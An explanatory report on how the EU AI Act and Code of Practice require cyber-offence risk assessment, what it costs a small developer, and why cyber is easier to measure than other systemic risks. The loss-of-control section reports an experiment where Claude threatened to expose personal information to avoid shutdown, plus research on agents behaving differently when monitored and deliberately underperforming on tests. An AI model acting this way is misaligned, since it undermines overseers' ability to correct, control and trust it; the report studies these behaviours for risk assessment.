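# Measuring the cyber-offence risk of AI models, and what the assessment costs a small developer

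## What cyber-offence risk is and who has to assess it

Cyber offence is the European Union's name for the risk that an AI model helps people carry out large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce such risks. General-purpose models can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots and coding assistants. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, gives the practical details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises these developers.

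Assessing this risk requires security specialists, computing time and a safe place to run simulated attacks. The largest developers have all of these, but the law can also apply to a company with a few dozen employees, which may have none of them.

### How attacks work, and where a model comes in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the flaw. An exploit alone is rarely enough for a successful attack. An intruder typically surveys the target, gains a first foothold (through an exploit, a stolen password or a deceptive email), obtains higher permissions and moves to other machines in the network before doing damage by copying data, encrypting files for ransom or stopping a physical process. Defenders can stop the attack at any stage, so an attacker needs more than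 skill at one stage to succeed.

A model on its own only produces output such as text. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose the next step without a person typing each instruction. A model that only answers questions can teach an attacker, but an agent can also carry out parts of the attack. Developers can create this ability without aiming for it. A commentary published on Mondaq attributes the security skills of Claude Mythos to the model's general ability to understand and change complex software. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude Mythos, restricted the model to vetted partners.

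Two more terms decide who falls under the law and what they can do about the risk. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, alter it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer can neither watch them nor take the model back. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic spent on producing the weights. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models a common approximation is

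C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the active ones) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 220 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to 6 × 2.2×10^11 × 1.5×10^13, or about 2×10^25 FLOP.

### What the law means by cyber offence

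Appendix 1.4 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk, defines cyber offence as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", such as critical infrastructure. A model can contribute to these risks by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact of offensive operations. The definition's examples of how this could happen are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling.

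Lower barriers and greater impact call for different evidence. Testing whether barriers have fallen means finding out what people with little skill can newly do, while greater impact may come from a practised group that works faster or hits more targets. A model could lower barriers but hardly increase impact, or the reverse.

Behind this definition stands the broader one of systemic risk in the AI Act. In the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, a systemic risk has three elements:

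- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

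The first element ties the legal concept to the most advanced models at any given time. A model that was among them in 2024 may be ordinary two years later. However, the threshold that brings a developer under the duty is a fixed number.

### Which models fall under the duty

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change this threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

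A hypothetical company shows what the rule means for a small developer. It has 60 staff, an annual turnover of €12 million and venture funding, and it has trained one open-weight model with 2×10^25 FLOP. If we assume for illustration that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the training run takes about 14 million chip-hours and costs about $28 million. Turnover alone would hardly cover that, so the company relies on investors to pay for compute ahead of revenue.

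Its model is at twice the threshold, so the presumption applies. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk, so publishing the weights would not remove those duties. Supplying a model free of charge in the course of a commercial activity still counts as placing it on the market.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. With the notification it may argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, it rejects the argument and the duty still applies. The example company has a reasonable case, since a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP is no longer among the most advanced. But the wording of the Act suggests that the exception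 is narrow, and the company would need evidence of what its model cannot do, which would mean running some of the tests it hoped to avoid.

The Commission may also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The developer can ask for a reassessment from six months after the designation, but must give new reasons.

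Many small companies adapt somebody else's model instead of training one from scratch. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, such a company becomes a provider itself, with a provider's duties, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold.

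The threshold for somebody who modifies the example company's model is about 6.7×10^24 FLOP. Training all its weights on a further billion tokens, a sizeable project for a small firm, takes about 1.3×10^21 FLOP, or one part in 15,000 of the original compute. Reaching the threshold would take some 5 trillion tokens. Ordinary adaptation falls far below the threshold, but a compute test of this kind could miss a modification that uses little compute and makes a model much more dangerous.

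### From notification to the report

Article 55 of the Act requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance or show the Commission another adequate means of complying. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, states that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. Following the Code is therefore good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find against a company that does so.

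Providers who sign the Code commit to a full assessment before they place a model on the market. It has four steps.

1. **Identify.** The provider lists the systemic risks that its model could pose and writes scenarios for each. Cyber offence is always on the list, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A signatory cannot leave it out on the ground that its model seems harmless.
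2. **Analyse.** The provider gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model itself. It then works out how harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity. After release it goes on monitoring.
3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The provider compares the result with risk tiers, levels that it has defined in advance in terms of capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. A safety margin allows for error, for example for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability.
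4. **Mitigate.** If the risk is not acceptable, the provider withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

An open-weight developer has fewer options at the fourth step than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs and widening access gradually, but once the weights are public, a user can switch a filter off and no one can reverse the release. Controlling the risk therefore depends almost entirely on the assessment before publication. The open-weight developer does have a lighter security duty, because the commitment to secure the weights against theft ends when it publishes them and does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

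The provider also adopts a Safety and Security Framework, its general description of how it manages these risks, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before release. By the time of release, it gives the AI Office a Model Report on the specific model. The report contains the provider's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the test results and how it obtained them, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by external evaluators. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim version without delay.

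The provider must update the report when something materially undermines its reasoning, such as a serious incident or the addition of new tools. For its most capable models, it must also update the report every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must submit a first incident report within five days of learning of that involvement.

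### Enforcement and fines

The obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The long postponements in the later Omnibus concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category for uses such as recruitment or medical devices. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the deferral covers only Chapter III of the Act. It therefore does not affect the rules on general-purpose models, which are in Chapter V.

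The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, request safeguards where it has serious and substantiated concerns, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements.

Because the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, the example company could be fined up to €15 million, which is more than its annual turnover of €12 million. Three per cent of that turnover is only €360,000. A firm with €500 million in turnover faces the same maximum. Summaries of the Omnibus list mitigated penalties among its benefits for small firms, but the rule that limits their fines to the lower amount is in Article 99 and covers only the fines in that article. Fines on providers of general-purpose models come under Article 101,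 which has no such rule in Osborne Clarke's amended text. The maximum is a poor guide to the likely fine, since the Commission must respect proportionality and take account of commitments under a code of practice.

### What small companies may do differently

Since the Omnibus, the Act has taken its definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap companies from two Commission recommendations. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap is larger than an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

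The example company is well within the SME limits. Its investors could affect whether it qualifies, because the staff and turnover of a controlling owner, and of other firms under the same control, can count towards the company's totals. There is an exception for venture capital funds that do not control the company.

For companies of either kind, the Future of Life Institute copy of the Code contains these reliefs:

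| Where in the Code | What the small company may do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 8 | Comply in simplified ways where proportionate, possibly with exemption from some reporting commitments | The recital states a principle and contains no list of exemptions |
| Commitment 7 | Give less detail in the Model Report, as far as its size and capacity make this necessary | The report is still due |
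| Measure 3.5 | Ask the AI Office for support or resources for monitoring after release | The monitoring, including free access for outside evaluators |
| Appendix 3.5 | Ask the AI Office for support or resources for external evaluation | The external evaluation, with the same exceptions as for large companies |
| Measure 8.1 | Give oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and have the board review the process periodically in place of a fuller audit structure | One senior manager must still support and monitor the risk work |

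These reliefs lighten reporting and management but do not lower the standard of the tests. Signatories of every size commit to state-of-the-art methods, a qualified team and an adequate computing budget, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Companies of any size can save more through a lighter assessment if their model is demonstrably no riskier than a reference model already assessed or on the market.

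Help from the AI Office is also uncertain, since the wording is that the Office "may" provide it. The independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that the Office's staff were exceptional but few and constantly under urgent deadlines. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. EU-funded test facilities might fill part of the gap.

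### How many small developers this concerns

Most small developers fall outside the duty because they train models with far less than 10^25 FLOP, adapt existing models with a tiny fraction of the original compute, or build products on models that other companies run. The Code's chairs assumed when drafting their text that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it.

The chairs also warned that the assumption might not last. In their statement, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it, add criteria based on capability, or set up a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. The number of companies would be smaller, since one large developer can account for dozens of models, but it could plausibly grow too. Chips and training methods improve while the threshold stays fixed, so passing it takes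 less investment each year, and the newcomers will tend to be smaller than the firms the chairs had in mind. At the end of July 2026, the threshold in the Act was still 10^25.

Whether the example company is covered depends on the measure a law uses. Illinois's law on audits of AI developers applies only to those with revenue above $500 million, which excludes the company and nearly every other start-up, however capable their models. Training compute is a better indicator than revenue of what a model might be able to do, but it doesn't show whether the developer can afford an assessment.

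## Why cyber offence is easier to measure than other systemic risks

The Code of Practice lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It does not rank cyber offence against the other three by severity or ease of measurement. The view that cyber offence is the most concrete and measurable of the four comes from researchers, and those who come closest to it word it more cautiously.

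Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, began with cyber partly because the field "lends itself to quantifying risk" (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), calls AI-enabled cyber offence "a concrete example" of the risks from advanced AI. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, comes closest to a ranking. It describes cybersecurity testing as "quite mature" and the testing of manipulation and loss of control as being in its early stages. This judgement is about the tests available in 2025 and could change as other fields catch up.

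Measurability can determine whether a developer assesses a risk at all. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, OpenAI and Meta list "measurable" among their criteria for including a risk. The review also found that most developers do not explain why they leave out manipulation or certain loss-of-control risks. A signatory of the Code, however, must assess all four risks, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call a mandatory floor in *Regulating AI Agents*. A small developer still has to divide its budget among the four, and may be tempted to spend most of it where the results seem most reliable.

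### A program can check whether an attack worked

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to obtain a hidden string that it can normally reach only by breaking into a system. A program compares the model's answer with the correct string, so no expert has to judge whether the attack was good enough. Two laboratories that run the same task should therefore agree on whether the model solved it. The check is crude, though, because an attempt that fails at the last step counts the same as one that never got started.

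Automatic marking also works for CBRN tests whose questions have known answers. But when a model writes a long laboratory procedure, it takes an expert or an experiment to find out whether it would work. Some tests avoid this problem by measuring something else. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which sorts test results by the Code's four risks, one CBRN test scores whether a model refuses direct requests for help with causing harm. This measures the model's safeguards, so a model that knows a great deal could still score well. Such a score is of little use to an open-weight developer, whose users can remove the safeguards.

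Manipulation succeeds when a person's beliefs or behaviour change, so the natural test uses human participants. Developers have built automated substitutes, such as one by OpenAI, mentioned by Vanschoren, in which a model tries to persuade another model to transfer money. A program can check whether the transfer happened as easily as it can check whether a flag was captured, but it is unclear how well the target model's weaknesses match a person's.

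### A replica can come close to the real activity

An attacker works by sending commands to computers, and an AI agent in a test does the same. The test can use real operating systems and software with real flaws on an isolated network. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contrasts cyber-attacks with CBRN risks because cyber-attacks can take place entirely in the digital domain, in theory without any human involvement. A biological attack requires someone to do laboratory work, and a model's written advice is only one of the factors that affect how that work turns out.

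A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, gives an idea of what it takes to measure that step. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, one group with help from mid-2025 AI models and the other with the internet alone. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, those figures represent four people and five people respectively.

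The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, so its result does not show that the models were no help. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% only if the true rate with a model is at least about 22%, more than three times as high. Detecting a doubling with the same reliability would have required over 300 people in each group. The models were also more than half a year old by the time the researchers published. A developer that wants an answer before releasing its next model can't easily wait for a trial like this, and a company with 60 staff is unlikely to be able to run one.

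The replica used in cyber testing has its own gaps. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office, write in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) that a realistic cyber test should take account of noisy inputs, system configurations, incomplete information and the human factor. Test networks can reproduce the first three with some effort. The human factor is harder to reproduce, since a real company has employees who open deceptive emails and security staff who notice odd behaviour and respond. A test without them could make an attack look harder than it is, because there is nobody to deceive, or easier, because there is nobody to evade, and the net effect on the score is hard to predict.

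### Developers can repeat tests and compare them with human times

Models do not give the same output every time, so one attempt at a task is weak evidence. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the standard error of the measured success rate after n attempts is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the true success rate is 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 attempts and about 1 point with 1,000. A developer can reset a virtual machine and run the attempts in parallel, paying for computing time but not for new volunteers. It can also run the same test on every version of the model to detect a jump in ability during training.

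A developer can measure precisely how well a model does on one task by running it a thousand times, but this doesn't show whether the task resembles what attackers do. The developer needs more varied tasks to find that out, and people with security skills have to write them.

A model's scores are easier to interpret when we know how long people take to solve the same tasks. A success rate of 30% on an unfamiliar test means little by itself, but it means more if skilled people needed four hours for the hardest tasks that the model solved. This information often exists already, because many capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions whose organisers recorded when the first team solved each one. These times understate how long most people would need, since the first team to finish is faster than a typical professional and far faster than a novice.

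Tests for other risks also use human completion times. Under loss of control, Vanschoren lists the time horizon measured by METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI agent completes half of the time. The measure can run out of hard enough tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set. Cyber tests with human times have the same problem once models solve the hardest task.

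### Attacks leave records and losses

A company hit by ransomware knows what it paid and how long its systems were down, and police, insurers and security firms collect records of such cases. The cyber report by Murray and colleagues cites an estimate that cybercrime causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes an analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. No comparable record exists for loss of control, and victims of manipulation may never find out about it.

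Researchers can check a forecast against these records and correct it. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses stay the same, researchers can look for the mistake.

Incident records have two limitations as evidence of this risk. They mostly describe ordinary crime, while the Code covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, which are much rarer. They also seldom show whether the attacker used a model, or whether the attack would have failed without one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that little data links realised harm directly to AI systems, which makes their method hard to validate. The one exception they name is biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years lets researchers at least set an upper limit on the risk.

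### Manipulation is more measurable than it looked

Manipulation testing has advanced since 2025, when Vanschoren's description of it as early-stage was reasonable. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) measured persuasion by its effect on real donations. It found AI systems nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money, and more persuasive than debate champions.

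This weakens any claim that only cyber offence can be measured, because the outcome is a sum of money, which is as easy to count as captured flags. The comparison with professionals is also a better human yardstick than competition times, because it measures the systems against people who do this work for a living.

A persuasion experiment is more realistic than a cyber test in one respect, because it can measure an effect on an actual person. Researchers may ask someone for a donation and observe what happens, but they may not attack a working hospital to see how much damage follows, so cyber tests use replicas.

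Cyber offence is still easier to measure in some respects. Each new measurement of persuasion needs new participants, so a developer cannot repeat it with each version of a model for just the cost of computing time. A donation in an experiment is also far removed from the risk in the Code, which is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. But a captured flag in a cyber test is similarly far removed from a large-scale attack.

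### Why loss of control is the hardest case

Appendix 1.3 of the Code distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). When a criminal misuses a model, the criminal supplies the intention, so the assessment mainly needs to establish whether the model can help. Loss of control depends on both capabilities and propensities. A model that could evade oversight but never tried to would pose little risk of this kind, so the assessment also has to cover how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm.

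*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the propensity part as understanding how often, and why, AI systems use such capabilities against their developers' preferences. The frequency is hard to measure because it depends on the situations the tester chooses.

In an experiment that Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt recount, Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated company, gave it access to internal emails and told it to pursue a broad goal. Claude learned from the emails that management planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment shows that the model can behave this way, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, where the same combination of a threat to the model, a secret and a single-minded instruction may hardly ever occur.

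A good result is also hard to interpret. Gardhouse and colleagues point to research indicating that AI agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. So a model may pass because it has no harmful tendency or because it recognised the test. Success on a cyber test is easier to interpret, because a model that breaks into the system without using a shortcut the testers overlooked has shown that it can. Failure is still ambiguous, since the model might have done better with different prompts or tools.

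Propensity can still complicate cyber tests. A model could recognise a test and underperform on purpose, and the Code requires signatories to minimise this risk in the evaluations they run for a full risk assessment. Cyber offence and loss of control can also occur together. The Next Web reported, in an article on the AI Office's new powers and a rogue agent, that an incident in July 2026 touched two of the four systemic risks, presumably these two. When an agent attacks a system that nobody told it to attack, the assessor can no longer assume that a human supplies the intention, and needs to know the model's propensity as well as its capability.

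### Capability, uplift and harm

The argument so far is mostly about capability, meaning what the model can do in a test. A developer also has to consider uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the other means available, and harm, which is the damage that results. The four risks compare differently on each:

| Risk | Capability | Uplift | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
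| Cyber offence | Automatic tests on real software | Trials with people who have and lack the model | Losses on record, but seldom traceable to a model |
| CBRN | Automatic tests of knowledge; practical work needs a laboratory | Slow and costly trials, such as that of Hong and colleagues | No recent biological weapon attacks, which gives an upper limit |
| Harmful manipulation | Experiments with people; automated substitutes use a model as the victim | Direct comparison with human persuaders, as by Hackenburg and colleagues | Small effects measurable in experiments, effects on whole populations hard to isolate |
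| Loss of control | Tests of skills such as long autonomous work | Mostly not applicable, since there need be no attacker to assist | Few events and no agreement among experts on likelihood |

Cyber offence is clearly easier to measure than other systemic risks only when the thing being measured is capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report with its own cyber tests, distinguishes an uplift scenario, in which a person and a model work together, from an autonomy scenario, in which the model carries out the whole attack. Automatic tests suit the autonomy scenario but are less informative about uplift, because a model that fails alone may still supply the one step a novice could not manage, and an expert with good tools may gain almost nothing from a model that succeeds alone.

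To measure cyber uplift directly, a developer would have to run a trial much like that of Hong and colleagues, recruiting people, giving some of them the model and comparing the groups. The trial would be cheaper because participants would need computers instead of a laboratory, and a program could check their results. But the sample size would be calculated the same way, so if few novices succeed without the model, detecting a doubling in their success rate would again take hundreds of people. Uplift also changes over time even if the model doesn't, because it depends on which other tools attackers can get.

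The step from uplift to harm is even less certain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the damage from a cyber-attack depends on its target. The same intrusion might cost a small shop a day's sales or stop a port for a week, and the model's test score would be the same in both cases.

Murray and colleagues give some evidence of how uncertain this step is. For one of the nine attack scenarios in their cyber report, they asked nine security experts to estimate the effect of AI at different test scores, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts' estimates of quantities (the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage) varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. The estimates of uplift also varied more as the test tasks became harder, and the hardest tasks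 matter most for the next generation of models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

A developer can therefore have a precise capability score and a very imprecise estimate of harm, and readers may assume that the estimate is as precise as the score. If the example company reports that its open-weight model solved 12% of a set of tasks, with a small margin of error, the figure covers only the most easily observed part of cyber-offence risk, though it looks like a measurement of the whole.

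### What public benchmarks covered in 2025

A risk can be measurable in principle without developers having measured it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the Code's list was covered by commonly used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks for comparing models. They took six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total, five of which large developers commonly reported, and used a language model to sort the questions by the capabilities and propensities in the Code. The model agreed substantially with human experts on a sample of 597 questions that the experts had also labelled (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

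Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber capability, or about one in 6,300. Of these, 29 came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, so they tested knowledge of attacks rather than the ability to carry one out. Even if the sorting missed half the relevant questions, the true number would be around 60.

Prandi and colleagues also added up the questions for each of the four systemic risks, and those totals need more care:

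| Risk | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability | What makes up most of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving | False statements and discriminatory bias |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities | A tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and lawlessness |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capability | Lawlessness |
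| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight | Misalignment with human intent |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation overstates how well that risk was tested, because most of it comes from questions on which a wrong answer counts as a "hallucination", and getting a history question wrong, for example, is not manipulation. Likewise, the questions on misalignment mostly test knowledge of ethical theories. The counts of direct capability are a better guide, and by that measure cyber offence was nearly as neglected as CBRN.

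Cyber tests existed in 2025 but were not regularly used as public evidence, which is easier to fix than a lack of tests. BountyBench and CyberGym, two of the three cyber tests that Mougan and colleagues use as examples, date from the first half of that year. The study by Prandi and colleagues does not show that good cyber tests were missing. They chose six benchmarks that developers used in public reports, none specific to cybersecurity, and left out pure coding tests as having little direct relevance to safety. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential, evaluations.

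Testers have since moved further from exam questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an expanded version of PACEbench, which tests whether a model can carry out attacks by itself in 32 separate environments across four scenarios. Mougan and colleagues point out that even specialised tests still cover only some kinds of attack. Their three examples all concern finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software, and leave out others such as breaking encryption. Progress in measuring loss of control is harder to see. In September 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* still drew part of its evidence on that risk from forced-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival. Answers to such questions are weak evidence of what a model would do with access to a real network.

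## Describing how a model could contribute to serious cyber harm

A score on a hacking test is evidence about a systemic risk only if somebody has written down how the tested ability would lead to harm. The Code of Practice therefore requires scenarios for each systemic risk, but it gives little guidance on writing them. In the Future of Life Institute copy of the Code, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and level of detail to the signatory. Signatories must then base their risk modelling on these scenarios, so a poor scenario weakens the rest of the assessment.

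The cyber report by Murray and colleagues describes each attack by its actor, its target and its vector, meaning the sequence of events that leads to harm. A tester needs more detail, and a workable template covers the attacker, the target, the stage where the model helps, the obstacle it removes, the harm, and the evidence that would rule the scenario out.

### What a testable scenario contains

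A harm scenario needs to specify the attacker's skill level, budget and time. Murray and colleagues use a scale from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). The Code's glossary gives a more concrete profile of a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no access to the target. The drafters meant this profile to describe the intruders a developer must keep away from its model weights, but it works equally well in a harm scenario.

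The description of the target should cover its defences as well as its sector. A hospital group with a night-shift security team and a rural clinic with one part-time administrator are both in the healthcare sector, but an attack that works on the clinic may fail against the hospital group.

Murray and colleagues describe the stage of the attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attacks into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to the final damage. They include a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would clearly defeat the whole attack. This keeps the scenario short and focuses testing on the stages the attack depends on.

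The obstacle is whatever stops the attacker today, such as a lack of skill, people or time. It matters less if the attacker can easily get around it without a model. For example, a criminal who can buy a stolen password for a small sum gains very little from a model that finds another way in.

An assessment needs a unit for measuring harm and a threshold above which harm counts as serious. Harm from extortion can be measured in euros, and harm from an attack on a water supply in hours of outage multiplied by the number of people affected. Murray and colleagues convert all harm into US dollars to compare scenarios, though they acknowledge that attacks can also cause physical and psychological harm and death.

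Finally, before testing, the developer writes down which result would lead it to drop the scenario. Otherwise, it can explain away a bad result or keep the scenario whatever the tests show.

### Choosing among possible scenarios

Attackers, targets and vectors combine into far more scenarios than anyone can test. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common, removed unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, kept only cases where they expected AI to help noticeably, and merged near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

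However, a developer that chose scenarios by counting past incidents would study the wrong attacks. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, found in its *Threat Landscape 2026* that 51.3% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it stops responding. Organisations in critical sectors described such attacks as background noise, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*. Financially motivated incidents made up only 29.3% of the 8,257 recorded (about 2,400), but ENISA considers them, especially ransomware, the most damaging in the short term.

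A scenario also has to be systemic, which a ransomware infection at one company is not. Damage can reach the required scale if many separate attacks happen at once, if one flaw or supplier exposes many organisations, or if other organisations cannot function without the target. The Code lists further features that make a risk more systemic, including harm that develops too fast for countermeasures, chain reactions, damage that is hard to reverse, and a few actors causing disproportionate harm.

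### Criminals who want money

In one family of scenarios, unskilled criminals use a model to supply the expertise they need to attempt extortion. The risk becomes systemic if enough newcomers can do this. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on a seller who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have built it without Claude. The case is good evidence that a model can replace a missing skill, but it doesn't show how many customers the seller had or how many victims they attacked.

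The more common uses of AI need less technical skill. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in an April 2026 assessment that criminals were increasingly using generative AI to tailor scams to their victims and automate fraud, according to a summary in The Brussels Times. ENISA's November 2026 assessment also includes deepfake audio and video, malware writing and faster searches for vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie.

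The claim that AI has increased the number of capable attackers is still conjecture. ENISA rated the EU's threat level "substantial" for the two years to July 2026, the same as in its previous assessment. But the rating does not yet take AI into account (Help Net Security, *EU cyber scores look healthy*, 2026), so the unchanged level is not evidence for or against this claim.

Established groups already have the skills but are limited by labour, so they could use a model to attack more victims at once. Anthropic's August 2025 report described one operator who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

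Speed matters because a group can attack many organisations through the same flaw before those organisations fix it. According to Spider's Web's *Unia Europejska ostrzega* (2026), a July 2026 paper on "machine-speed threats" by ENISA (2026) puts the time needed to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack at as little as 15 minutes, and cites research in which intruders took a median of 72 minutes from first access to removing data. By contrast, Help Net Security reports that 45% of the IT service providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems.

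These figures make simultaneous attacks plausible, but they do not show how much of the speed comes from AI. Ten times as many break-ins would also not necessarily bring in ten times as much ransom, because a group still has to negotiate with victims and launder the payments.

### Shared software and shared suppliers

A previously unknown flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it, so this family is systemic almost by definition. The obstacle is that finding such flaws takes scarce expert labour, but there is good evidence that AI is reducing this obstacle. Spider's Web reports an example from ENISA's July paper, in which an organisation identified about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and almost 500 a year later. With advanced AI tools, reports then reached about 500 a day.

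That evidence is about defenders finding flaws. It is less certain whether attackers will find the important flaws first and exploit them before anyone installs a fix. ENISA's researchers see the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks approaching zero, according to Infobae's *Los electrodomésticos inteligentes, bajo amenaza* (2026). The article also describes a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that led several EU governments to take their sites offline, but it does not attribute the flaw's discovery to a model.

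An attacker can also reach many victims by breaking into a company that supplies them. Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) describes how ransomware at one IT supplier in Sweden disrupted the human resources systems of about 200 municipal and regional authorities. Attackers have also tampered with software libraries that other developers build into their products.

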